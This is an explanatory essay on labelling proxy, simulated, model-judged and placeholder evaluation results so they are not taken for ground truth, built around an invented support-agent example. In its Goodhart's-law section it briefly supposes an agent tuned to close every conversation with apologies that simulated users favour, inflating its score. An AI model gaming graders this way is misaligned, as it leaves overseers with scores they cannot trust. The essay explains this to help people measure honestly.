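# Labelling proxy and simulated evaluation results so that they are not taken for ground truth

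## What proxy and simulated results are, and what a label must say

An evaluation result is a number that people use to judge how well a system works, such as the share of questions a chatbot answers correctly or the share of callers whose problem a support service solves. Often nobody has measured the thing that matters, because that would take too long or cost too much, and another number is used instead. A program may have checked something easier, or a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) may have played the customer or graded the answers. Occasionally a person has just typed in a figure to make a page look finished. Most of these substitutes are useful, and some are unavoidable. But when a table lists one under the same heading as a direct measurement, readers can mistake it for one, because the numbers look the same.

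### The terms

Someone deciding whether to water the garden this morning needs to know how much rain fell on it overnight. That rainfall is the *target quantity*, the quantity the decision depends on. The rain gauge at an airport ten kilometres away supplies a *proxy*, a real measurement of something else used in place of the target quantity. A weather service may also use a computer model of the atmosphere to estimate the rainfall at the garden's postcode. That estimate is a *simulated signal*, a value from a model or program that imitates the process that would have produced the real one. A phone app that shows "0 mm" until its data have loaded is displaying a *placeholder value*, which a programmer made up so that the screen looks complete. A gauge in the garden gives the *reference measurement*, the best available direct measurement of the target quantity. It still has some error, because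 wind carries some of the drops past the opening.

*Ground truth* means the values that people treat as correct when they check other values against them. If the weather service tests its model against readings from a few hundred gauges, those readings are its ground truth, even though wind causes errors in them. The term comes from meteorology, where it meant information observed on the ground instead of by remote sensing, according to *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024). CLAIM asks authors to write "reference standard" instead, because "ground truth" suggests certainty, while an expert's diagnosis from a scan may be doubtful. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting standard for studies of medical tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has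 the condition. It keeps "gold standard" for a method without error.

Endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it, shows why doctors are careful about the wording. Surgery, with or without laboratory examination of the tissue, has long been the reference for diagnosis, but *The problem with the 'truth'* points out that both methods have known limits. If a developer instead trains a model on scans marked up by a radiologist, the model may learn to repeat that radiologist's opinion. Either choice can be defensible, but readers need to know which one the developer made.

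### How a value was made, and how accurate it is

The terms above classify values by how they were obtained, not by how close they are to the target. A good weather model, for example, may well estimate rainfall more accurately than a gauge under a tree.

The nearest evidence for AI systems comes from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The study used τ-bench, a public test in which an agent (a language model that can look up and change records) serves the customers of an airline and a shop. Another language model normally plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer across 165 tasks, then had 31 language models do the same with the same agent. They sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, measured the gap in each band between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people,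 and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the tasks. The average gap was 9.6 percentage points for the best simulator and 8.1 points between one group of people and another. On this one measure, replacing people with the best simulator changed the results only slightly more than replacing them with different people.

That does not prove that a simulation can be better than a measurement, because the simulators were judged throughout by comparison with people, who were paid volunteers playing a part from written instructions. The simulator that did best on outcomes was also more polite than people, with 49% of its turns polite compared with 15.3% of theirs. With most of the general-purpose models, the agent succeeded more often than it did with people, at rates of up to 77.8% compared with 63.6%.

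The same study shows that a measurement can be poor even when it isn't simulated. τ-bench scores each conversation with a rule check, a script that compares the database as the agent actually left it with the state the task called for. Yet the participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed it to be failures or only partial successes. Faulty tasks, which later audits found in this version of the test, may explain some of this large mismatch.

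How a value was made matters to a reader, separately from its accuracy, mainly because different kinds of value go wrong for different reasons. The airport gauge misleads when showers are local, and the weather model misleads when its assumptions fail. A simulated result can also change even if the product hasn't changed. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's shop tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points with the language model that played the user. Someone who mistook that rate for a count of satisfied customers would wrongly look for the cause of the variation in the agent.

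### A running example

The following case and its figures are invented. A company wants to use an agent to answer customers' questions, and the team testing it reports four results, each labelled "success rate".

| Success rate | How the team got it |
|---|---|
| 91% | An automatic rule check compared the company's records after each test conversation with the records that a correct answer would have left |
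| 84% | Simulated users, which are language models playing customers, talked to the agent and marked each problem as solved or not |
| 80% | A judge model, which is a language model that grades the agent's work, read 5,000 conversations from a pilot with real customers |
| 71% | Human reviewers read 200 of those 5,000 conversations, which the team picked at random |

The team's own table has only the first column. A demo page for management also shows a satisfaction score of 4.5, which a programmer typed in to see how the page would look.

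If the company has decided to launch at 80% or more, three of the four figures meet the threshold and the reviewers' figure does not. The decision therefore depends on what "success rate" means. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) offers the template "measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population". In that form, the company wants to measure the share (amount) of problems solved (concept) in support conversations (instances) with the customers who will write in after the launch (population). The heading "success rate" specifies the amount, only vaguely indicates the concept, and omits the instances and the population.

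Even the concept being measured differs from row to row. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluating AI systems is a measurement problem of a kind familiar to social scientists, and proposes a framework with four levels: the broad concept, a precise definition of it, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements. A mismatch can arise between any two levels. The rule check defines a solved problem as a correct database record, while the reviewers presumably had something closer to a satisfied customer in mind. A refund that arrives with no explanation would therefore count as solved under the rule check, but perhaps not to the reviewers.

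None of the four figures is the target quantity. The reviewers' 71% comes closest and serves as the reference measurement, but it has two kinds of error. Reviewers misjudge some conversations, since a transcript doesn't show whether the refund reached the customer. There is also sampling error. With only 200 conversations, the margin is about 6 points on either side (at the usual 95% level), so the reviewers might have arrived at anything from 65% to 77% had they read the whole pilot. The judge model graded 5,000 conversations, so its 80% has a margin of about 1 point, but that margin covers only sampling error. If the judge model is too lenient, grading more conversations doesn't fix that. The team can, however, use the 200 conversations that both the reviewers and the judge model graded to correct the 80%.

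Readers also can't assume that a language model will rate an agent more leniently than people do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.1 fill in the same questionnaire as their participants. It rated the agent much more human-like than the participants did, by 55% of the rating scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

### The four parts of a label

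A label is a statement attached to a value that lets a reader judge what the value is good for. It has to answer four questions:

1. What did somebody observe?
2. What produced the value?
3. How did the value compare with a reference measurement?
4. Which decisions can it support?

The label for the 84% should say that the team observed an agent talking to language models and that no customer took part. It should also name the population. Seshadri and colleagues ran a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users were a worse substitute for some people than for others, and worst for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A label that describes the population only as "customers" is too broad even when the customers are real.

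The label must name the instrument that produced the value, whether that is a script, a judge model with its version and instructions, or a group of people. Human ratings need this part of the label as much as other values do. Tejani and colleagues ask authors to report how many people marked up the images, their qualifications and instructions, and how much they disagreed. Such requirements are now common in radiology, where *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* found that 13 of 16 sets of guidelines require authors to define the reference standard or describe how people annotated the data. A longer record, the value's *provenance*, should support this part of the label by listing the source, run and processing steps that the value came from. For the satisfaction score of 4.5, the whole provenance entry is "typed in by hand".

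Medicine has established terms for how well a proxy has been compared with its reference. Drug trials often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a laboratory or imaging result measured in place of how patients feel, function or survive. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) grades surrogates by how much is known about them. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A reasonably likely one has a strong scientific rationale but not enough clinical data, and a validated one has clinical data showing that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. US regulators have required further trials after approving drugs on the basis of reasonably likely surrogates. On this scale the 84% is at best a candidate, because nobody has yet compared the simulated users with real ones. Its label can say "not compared", which is more useful than leaving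 the entry out.

The word "validated" alone on a label is weaker evidence than it looks, because the check may have been poor. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as a wrong goal, an instruction to approve broken work, or a bias towards one agent. Three published methods for checking simulators each caught only five or six of the ten, and none caught the bias. The methods' combined scores even ranked users told to accept broken work above the unaltered ones. The researchers' own set of checks caught all ten, but they had chosen the faults themselves. A label should therefore name the check and give its result. For the judge model, the label should show the 80% on the full 5,000 beside the reviewers' 71% on 200 of them.

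The FDA-NIH glossary calls a measure "fit-for-purpose" when its level of validation is enough for the proposed use, so a measure can be fit for one use and unfit for another. The team can sensibly use simulated users to find crashes or to throw out a clearly worse version of the agent in an afternoon, but the 4.5 doesn't support any decision about the agent. A launch decision depends on a claim about real customers, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues want evidence from people for such claims. They suggest using simulators for the broad comparison, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions hold.

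### Missing labels and made-up results

The programmer who typed in 4.5 as a placeholder customer score did nothing wrong, because designers routinely fill pages with invented numbers. If a manager later copies the score into a presentation, believing that customers gave it, the presentation is false. But the manager made an honest mistake, because the score wasn't labelled as invented.

The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *Research misconduct* (2020), defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". It counts leaving out results as falsification if the record then no longer represents the research accurately, and it excludes honest error from misconduct. Guidance from the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2025) adds that an action that looks like misconduct may turn out to be honest error. These rules apply to research with US public health funding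 and not to a software company's test results, but the same distinctions are useful there. A programmer who reports the 4.5 as a customer rating, knowing where it came from, has fabricated a result. A team that deletes the 71% because it makes the table look worse is close to falsification, even if it labels the other three results well.

Misconduct under the US rules can be reckless as well as deliberate. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* reports that a revision of the rules now defines recklessness as "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". A manager who knows that demo pages usually contain invented numbers, and copies numbers from one without asking whether they are real, comes close to meeting that definition.

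Labels help prevent honest mistakes. They do little to stop someone who means to deceive, because a false label is as easy to write as a false number. They do make it harder to pass off deliberate deception as a mistake, because someone who removed the words "typed in by hand" can't easily claim ignorance.

### The order of the work

The team first lists every figure, including the 4.5 that nobody thinks of as a result, and records how each was made. A score that mixes several kinds, such as an average of the 91% and the 84%, needs its own entry. The team then compares each stand-in with the reference measurement, where there is one. It words the label only after this check, because two of the label's four parts depend on what the check found. Next, the team marks the value wherever it appears, including the printed table, the data file, the code and any prompt that passes the value to a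 language model. It also has to keep the label attached when a colleague copies the number into a slide. Finally, somebody other than the person who wrote the labels audits them to see whether they are still there and still true.

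## Why an unlabelled number gains trust it has not earned

In the invented support example, managers deciding whether to launch may take the simulated users' 84% for the share of real customers the agent helps, even though nobody has lied or changed the number. A variable name can overstate what was measured, a summary can leave out the method, and a manager can treat the measure as the goal. Readers can also give figures more weight than remarks, forget where a number came from, or mistake one repeated result for several.

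Experiments support the claims about goals, figures and lost sources. The claims about names, summaries and repetition are based on argument and observation. None of the experiments used test results for AI systems, so applying their findings to the 84% is an inference.

### The name in the log file

Suppose the team runs 1,000 simulated conversations. After each one, the language model playing the customer judges whether the problem was solved, and a program logs "solved: true" or "solved: false". A second program divides the 840 "true" entries by 1,000 and saves the result as `success_rate`. The names `solved` and `success_rate` describe what the programmers wanted to know, but the log only records how often one language model approved of another's work.

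In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) criticised AI researchers for using grand names, which he called "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine, who retells the essay for programmers, gives "theorem" and "understand" as examples. A researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to demonstrate. Other people who read the name may assume it too, but the researcher himself is the most likely to be misled. In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) takes from a later paper by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, McDermott recommends calling the loop "G0034" instead, to see whether the researcher can still convince anyone that it does some part of understanding.

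The same test works on the log file. If the team renames `success_rate` to `g0034`, a value of 0.84 won't impress anyone until someone explains how the program computed it. Renaming the metric helps readers separate their confidence in the evaluation from the confidence they get from the word "success". McDermott argued from programs he knew and ran no experiment, so his essay doesn't show how often a name misleads people or by how much.

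In 1904 the psychologist Edward Thorndike, crediting the philosopher Herbert Aikins, described a related mistake, the "jingle" fallacy of assuming that two things are the same because they have the same name. A reader of the team's table may make this mistake on seeing 91% in one row and 84% in the next, both under "success rate", and conclude that the agent got worse by 7 points. A neutral name would keep the word "success" from misleading anyone, but if the team called all four rows "G0034", readers would still compare them as if they measured the same thing.

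In 1927, Truman Kelley described the opposite mistake, the "jangle" fallacy of assuming that two names must refer to two different things. If one department calls the score from simulated users "resolution rate" and another calls it "customer success", a director may mistake the same 84% for two separate results.

### The reasoning that stays behind

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called what happens next "uncertainty absorption". Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The recipient can no longer check the reasoning and has to decide how far to trust the sender.

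An engineer who reads the log behind the 84% may notice that the simulated customers thanked the agent for refunds that never arrived, or that most of the failures came from one type of complaint. She writes to her manager, "84% success with simulated users, some odd cases, looks promising." The manager has room for one line on a slide and writes "Success rate: 84%". Each of them made a reasonable choice about what the next reader needed. The odd cases are still in the log, but the people making the decision don't know about them.

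March and Simon thought organisations needed this practice, and they didn't regard it as misconduct. Directors who had to read every log would have little time left to make decisions. But March and Simon also pointed out that the practice gives influence to whoever writes the summary, because everyone further along depends on that person's judgement. Their account is a theory of how organisations work, and they offered no experiment measuring how much confidence rises when the evidence is left out.

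A lost label is probably harder to notice when the result is a number, although that too is an inference. A careful director who reads "it mostly worked" might ask what "mostly" means, but "84%" looks as exact on the slide as it did in the log, whether a person or a language model wrote the summary in between.

### Treating the measure as the goal

Accounting researchers use the word *surrogation* for managers' tendency to treat a measure as if it were the thing it stands for. For example, a company that wants loyal customers surveys them once a year, and after a while its managers treat the survey score as if it were loyalty.

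In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) ran two experiments on how pay affects this tendency, comparing managers whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal with managers whose pay depended on several. They expected more surrogation with a single measure, and the results supported this. They based their prediction on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick on *attribute substitution*, in which a person faced with a hard question answers an easier one without noticing the switch. In the launch meeting, the hard question is whether the agent will solve customers' problems, and the easier one is whether 84 is more than 80.

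Pay makes surrogation worse but isn't necessary for it. *Surrogation*, a research paper on measurement and mental effort, reports that managers surrogated when a measure was merely present, with no pay attached. It also supports the idea that keeping the measure and the goal apart takes more effort than merging them. Black, Kirwan and colleagues looked for signs of that effort by recording brain activity while people processed measures and strategic objectives. Brain activity differed between the two in roughly the way it differs between concrete and abstract words, and people with more brain activity and longer response times surrogated less. This association fits the idea that thinking harder reduces surrogation, but the people who took longer may have differed in other ways, so it doesn't establish that a manager told to think for another minute would judge the 84% better.

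Michael Harris and Bill Tayler turned this research into advice for companies in an article that ran in the NZ Herald. They suggest using several metrics, tying pay less closely to metrics, and having the people who carry out a strategy help make it. They warn that just talking to those people about the strategy isn't enough. The two experiments support using several metrics, but the support team would have to choose them carefully. Its 84% and 80% both come from language models judging conversations, so they may share the same errors. Adding the reviewers' 71% would do more to remind managers that no single figure is the goal.

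Surrogation can happen even when people know how a number was made. A manager may know that language models produced the 84%, and say so when asked, but still plan the launch as if raising that number were the same task as helping customers. A label corrects a false belief about the source, but it may not be enough to change this habit.

### Figures beside words

Managers seldom base a decision on a single number. Suppose the slide shows 84%, but the head of support says that customers in the pilot often seemed confused about their refunds. The figure and the remark support different conclusions.

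In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) studied choices of roughly this kind in 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In a typical experiment, participants chose between two options, each with a strength and a weakness. The researchers randomly selected which attribute to show as a number and showed the other in words, symbols or a bar graph. One experiment offered a cheap hotel with three stars and an expensive one with five. Some participants saw the prices as "$100" and "$400" and the ratings as rows of stars, while others saw the ratings as "3.0" and "5.0" and the prices as rows of dollar signs.

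In every case below, more people chose an option when they saw its strength as a number. If the format made no difference, each option would be about equally popular in both versions.

| Option | Chosen when its strength was a number | Chosen when its weakness was a number |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel with the better rating and higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with the better management grade and worse calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
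| Conference site with better connections and worse sustainability | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Worker with the better maths score and worse angles score | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity with better finances and worse culture, in-person donors | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| The same charity, representative US sample | 56.0% | 25.9% |

Chang and colleagues call this *quantification fixation*. The choices between workers and between charities involved real money. Participants earned a bonus based on how well their chosen worker did in a trivia quiz, and maths scores predicted quiz results better than angles scores did. Those who saw the angles scores as numbers made worse choices and earned 6% less.

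Another experiment shows that mixing formats causes the shift. Participants chose which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay. When both likelihoods were numbers, 27.9% picked the engineer more likely to advance, and when both were in words, 32.7% did, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The share rose to 44.2% when only the likelihood of advancing was a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the likelihood of staying was. This happened even though participants had a key that translated the words into percentages.

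Chang and colleagues think people give numbers more weight because numbers are easy to compare. In one test, participants chose between two plans for a park, one with a greater benefit to the community and one more efficient. With easy scores such as 75/100, 84.1% chose the plan with the greater benefit when they saw benefit as a number, against 75.0% when they saw efficiency as a number. With awkward scores such as 51/68, which has the same value, the figures were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the number no longer had an advantage. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more prone to the fixation, so having confident analysts isn't a safeguard. Actual skill with numbers made no clear difference.

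The researchers also tested other explanations. The effect survived when the numbers were ranges instead of exact values, so false precision doesn't seem to be the main cause. In a restaurant experiment, participants didn't rate an attribute as more important when they saw it as a number. But the researchers didn't test whether people find numbers more trustworthy, and they leave that question for later work. Their evidence is therefore about how much weight people give a figure when choosing, and people can give a figure too much weight without trusting it more.

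For the launch meeting, this suggests that the 84% could outweigh the remark about refunds simply because the remark has no number. It doesn't imply that the 84% would outweigh the reviewers' 71% if both were on the slide. Chang and colleagues didn't study labels, but readers may also underweight a note saying "simulated users, not compared with real customers", because it too is words beside a figure. They might give more weight to a label that states the result of the check as a number.

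### When readers lose track of the source

Suppose the slide had been labelled "simulated users", and a director read the label and mentally discounted the result. Two months later she remembers the 84%. Since the middle of the last century, psychologists have studied whether people in her position also remember the discount.

In the classic experiment, published in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on current topics, such as whether an atomic submarine was feasible. They told some students that an article came from a trustworthy source and others that the same text came from an untrustworthy one. For the submarine article, the sources were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Right after reading, students moved towards the article's position more often if they believed the source was trustworthy. About four weeks later, the difference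 had largely disappeared, because agreement had fallen among students given the trusted source and risen among those given the distrusted one. Psychologists call the delayed rise the *sleeper effect*.

Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students could still remember the sources but no longer connected them with the content, so a student thinking about submarines didn't think of *Pravda* unless somebody asked. In 1953, Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested this by reminding some participants of the source just before the delayed questionnaire, and the difference between the sources returned. The discount may therefore be recoverable if the label is there when people use the number.

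Later attempts to reproduce the sleeper effect had mixed results. Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald reported in 1974 that a series of experiments had failed to produce a real rise in agreement over time. In 1988 Anthony Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues found that they could produce one reliably under particular conditions, above all when people learned of the reason for doubt *after* they had taken in the message. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín reviewed the experiments in 2004 and also found that this timing mattered.

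The effect is therefore real but conditional, and the experiments mostly used persuasive articles, which give people arguments to remember, as a bare percentage does not. The director's belief in the 84% may never rise as agreement with the *Pravda* article did. But the figure could still mislead her launch decision if she remembers it after forgetting why she should discount it. These findings concern human memory, and how the source of a number in a prompt affects a language model's output is a separate question.

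### One result, cited many times

Once the 84% is on a slide, other people start to use it. A product plan cites the slide, a sales presentation cites the plan, and a paper for the board cites both. The board now has several documents that appear to agree, but all of them depend on one test run.

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces this process through the medical literature on inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Greenberg studied a claim many researchers believed, that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein better known from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. He collected the 242 papers that discussed the relevant molecules and the 675 citations supporting their statements, and mapped which papers cited which.

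Ten of the papers mattered most because they contained experimental data on the claim. Four of these, all from one laboratory, supported it, and the other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical tissue sample contains thousands of fibres. The four supporting papers still received 94% of the citations to these data. Two of the six less-cited papers came from the same laboratory as the four supporting ones, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the neglect.

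Most of the growth in support then came from papers with no data on the question. Between 1996 and 2007, supporting citations grew sevenfold, to 636. Citation paths, the chains leading from one paper to the next, grew 777-fold, to more than 220,000. Four review articles by a single research group lay on 95% of all the paths. A scientist who followed the references would have met the claim repeatedly, usually through the same few articles.

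Greenberg also found a hypothesis being cited as fact. Some early papers suggested that the build-up of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. Later papers cited them and stated that the build-up comes first, though no new experiment had shown this. Nine of the 37 citations supporting this claim led to papers that contained no statement about timing. He found similar distortions in eight of the nine funded grant proposals he examined, and some applicants used the supposed fact to justify their funding requests.

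Greenberg suspects that an *information cascade* keeps researchers relying on such a chain even after they discover it. In a cascade, people follow the prevailing view instead of their own information because they gain by doing so. Following it can help a scientist publish and win grants. Many researchers may also never have heard of the contrary data, since no review article mentioned it.

Greenberg studied in detail one belief in one field, which he chose himself, so his study can't show how common the pattern is. The work required judgement about what each paper meant, although a second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers. Greenberg inferred the community's belief from the pattern of citations without asking scientists what they thought, and he didn't test whether the claim about the protein was true.

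The company's chain is shorter, and a careful reader could protect the board by checking whether each document's author measured anything. The plan, the presentation and the board paper contain no measurements of their own, so the reader would have to go back to the log file. If the 71% never reached a slide, nobody will have cited it, and its absence from later documents will look like a lack of contrary evidence.

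### How this differs from Goodhart's law

People who distrust metrics often quote Goodhart's law, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* gives in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is about what people do to a number once they have a reason to raise it. Suppose the engineers get simulated users to mark 95% of problems as solved by having the agent end every conversation with a warm apology that language models like. Real customers are no better off, and the score has become a worse measure of how well the agent serves them.

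In the story of the 84%, nobody has tried to raise the figure. On the day of the decision it is as good or bad a guide to real customers as it was in the log file, but readers now trust it more. Managers could still mistake simulated customers for real ones even if their company stopped all optimisation and abolished every bonus.

The two problems are easy to confuse, partly because writers use the same words for both. The Inexact Sciences, for example, describes Goodhart's law as incentives distorting behaviour and then calls the general mechanism "surrogation", a term that accounting researchers also apply where no incentive exists. But the two problems need different remedies. An accurate label can correct a reader who has misunderstood how the team got the 84%, but it can't stop engineers from tuning the agent to please simulated users. After any such tuning, a statement that the simulated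 users came within a few points of the human reviewers may no longer be true, so the team would have to repeat the comparison.

Over-trust can also lead to the problem Goodhart's law describes, in which pressure to raise a measure makes it less accurate. Managers at the US bank Wells Fargo, one of Harris and Tayler's examples, wanted lasting relationships with customers and measured them by how many products each customer held. Staff under pressure to raise that number opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The pressure was easier to apply while managers regarded another account as the same thing as a closer relationship. A support team that believes its 84% is a count of satisfied customers has a similar reason to spend the next six months pushing it to 95%.

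## Listing the signals and classifying each by how it was made

Before the support team can label anything, it needs to list every figure that may influence the launch and find out how each one was made. Tracing the figures to their sources takes most of the effort. Once the team knows where a figure came from, it can usually classify it by answering a few questions.

### Working back from the decision

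A team should start from the decision, because a list of only what it thinks of as results will miss some of the numbers that matter. Someone opens the launch slides, the board paper and the demo page, and marks every number that could change a director's mind. This catches the made-up satisfaction score of 4.5 and the claim in the business case that the agent will save £420,000 a year (another invented figure).

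Some numbers affect decisions without anyone reading them. If a program automatically rejects any new version of the agent that scores below 75% with simulated users, that score helps determine which version customers get, so it belongs on the list too.

The team then traces each number back through the files, scripts or people that produced it, stopping only at an observation, a model's output or somebody's guess.

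Tracing can turn up facts that the original table left out. The 91% came from test conversations, but the table doesn't show who played the customers. Suppose tracing shows that engineers typed the customers' lines from a script. It also shows that an analyst calculated the £420,000 by estimating from last year's volume that customers would send 100,000 enquiries, then multiplying that by the 84% and by £5, the cost in the accounts of an enquiry that staff handle.

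### Six classes and five questions

Six classes cover the figures in the example. Each leads to a different follow-up question.

| Class | How the value came about | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Directly measured | Somebody observed the target quantity by the best available method | How large is the method's own error? |
| Proxy | Somebody measured something else | How closely does it follow the target? |
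| Judged by a model | A model decided how each real case counted | How often do people agree with the model? |
| Simulated | A model or program imitated the people or events | Whom did it imitate, and how well? |
| Estimated or imputed | Somebody calculated a value for cases that nobody observed | What did they assume? |
| Placeholder | Somebody made the value up | When will a real value replace it? |

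To impute a value is to fill a gap in the data with a figure worked out from the rest, such as an average. To find the class, the team asks these questions in order and stops at the first "yes":

1. Did somebody make the value up? It is a placeholder.
2. Did a model or program play the part of the people or events that the value describes? It is simulated.
3. Did somebody calculate it for cases that nobody observed? It is estimated or imputed.
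4. Did a model decide how each case counted? It is judged by a model.
5. Did somebody measure something other than the target quantity? It is a proxy. If not, it is directly measured.

The order of the questions matters because a value can fit more than one class. For the 84% figure, language models played the customers and also marked the problems as solved, so the answer to both questions 2 and 4 is "yes". The team classifies the figure as simulated, because the lack of real customers is more basic than the use of a model for marking, and adds a note that a model also did the marking.

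The 4.5 is classified at question 1 and the estimate of 100,000 enquiries at question 3. The judge model's 80% is classified at question 4, because the customers in the pilot were real. The 91% is classified as a proxy at question 5, because the script checked only database records. If a language model had typed the customers' lines, it would have been classified as simulated.

Question 5 takes the most judgement. It is more useful to reserve "directly measured" for the reference measurement, and list its known errors beside it, than to apply the question strictly. A strict reader could answer "yes" even for the reviewers' 71%, since it isn't the target quantity either, and then hardly any evaluation result would count as directly measured. Once the class is chosen, the team can store it with the number, for instance as a short code in the data file.

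### Values made of several kinds

A manager who wants one figure for the slide might average the 91%, the 84% and the 80%. The mean is 85%, which is above the 80% threshold, but no person judged any of the conversations to produce it. Adding the reviewers' 71%, the only figure based on human judgement, lowers the mean to 81.5%, which still passes even though the reviewers' figure fails.

Accountants deal with a similar problem. Companies report some of their assets at *fair value*, the price they would receive for selling the asset in an orderly transaction on the date in question. That is easy to find for a share that trades every day and hard for a stake in a private firm. IFRS 13, the international standard published by the IFRS Foundation, therefore sorts the inputs to a valuation into three levels, and the US rules, now known as ASC 820, do the same:

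- Level 1 inputs are unadjusted prices in an active market for an identical asset.
- Level 2 inputs are other things that people can observe, such as the price of a similar asset or a market interest rate.
- Level 3 inputs are unobservable, such as a company's own forecast of the cash that an asset will bring in.

FASB, the US accounting standard-setter, distinguishes between market data from sources independent of the company and the company's own assumptions about what buyers and sellers would assume.

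When a valuation mixes inputs, the whole value takes the level of its lowest-level input that is significant to the result. Corporate Counsel Business Journal gives the example of a valuation that relies significantly on estimated future cash flows, which is classified as Level 3. If the team applied this rule, it could not label either the £420,000 or the mean of 85% as measured, because both depend on simulated customers.

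The rule's main attraction is that nobody can improve a number's class by mixing it with a better one. Buying the number from somebody else doesn't improve its class either. The committee that interprets the international standards has noted that the level of a third party's price depends on the inputs the third party used. By the same logic, a testing firm's score based on simulated users still counts as simulated when the company buys it.

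Companies can still report a low-level valuation, but they must explain it more fully. Under IFRS 13, they must disclose figures for the significant unobservable inputs to Level 3 values and, for assets they revalue regularly, explain how sensitive the values are to those inputs. They must also report movements into and out of Level 3 and give reasons. A support team could likewise accept simulated results if they come with more explanation than measured ones.

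IFRS 13 leaves the meaning of "significant" to judgement, so a team that wants its number in a better class can argue that its weakest input hardly matters. Recalculating the result with a different value for that input helps to settle such arguments. Using 71% instead of 84% reduces the saving from £420,000 to £355,000. If the launch pays for itself only when the saving is above £400,000, the simulated input is significant.

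People may also misread the level as a grade for accuracy. Suppose important news breaks after the stock market closes and a company adjusts the closing price to allow for it. The adjusted price may be closer to fair value, but under IFRS 13 it drops to a lower level. Similarly, if the team used the reviewers' verdicts to correct the judge model's 80%, the result would move into the estimated class even if it was a better guide to real customers.

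This confusion has caused trouble in accounting. According to FASB staff, many users of the board's standard complained that the hierarchy may seem to favour the last price paid, even if the seller was in distress and the price needed a significant adjustment. An evaluation team might likewise put too much trust in its 91% because a script did observe something.

Accountants have agreed on an order for their three levels, but proxies, simulated values and model judgements have no good general order, so "the lowest input" to an evaluation score often has no clear meaning.

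The team can keep most of the benefit with a narrower version of the rule. A mixed value counts as directly measured only if all its significant inputs were directly measured. Otherwise, the team lists the classes of the inputs without ranking them. The entry for the 85% would then read "mean of a proxy, a simulated value and a model's judgements; no person judged any conversation". After reading this, the manager may decide not to use the mean, which would be the best outcome because 85% isn't the success rate for any group of customers.

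### Few classes or many

Six classes may seem too many when accountants manage with three. A shorter list, such as "measured", "stand-in" and "made up", is quicker to apply and easier to remember. Colleagues would also disagree less often about where a number belongs, since they wouldn't have to decide, for example, whether the 84% is simulated or judged by a model.

But the short list leaves out information a reader needs to look for errors. Both the 91% and the 84% would count as stand-ins, though they can mislead for different reasons. The accounting rules allow for this problem. Under IFRS 13, companies may need to split Level 3 assets into more groups than other assets because Level 3 values are more uncertain and subjective.

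A long list of classes creates its own problems. A team could separate expert ratings from those of paid volunteers, or simulated users who follow a script from those who improvise. Each split creates new borderline cases, and people in a hurry will pick whichever class looks nearest. It is reasonable to add a class only if it would change the reader's next question. Otherwise, the detail can go in a note.

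The team can also use both lists, recording all six classes in its own files and merging the middle four into "stand-in" for readers with little time. The six classes are easy to merge later, but separating them after they have been merged means tracing every number again.

### When a proxy passes for ground truth

The most damaging classification mistake is labelling a proxy as ground truth. Every later check then compares the system with the proxy, and good results give people unwarranted confidence.

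The best-known case comes from US health care. Many hospitals there use commercial algorithms to help choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used algorithm. It was supposed to find the patients who needed the most care, but it predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Cost seems a sensible proxy for need because sicker people generally need and receive more treatment.

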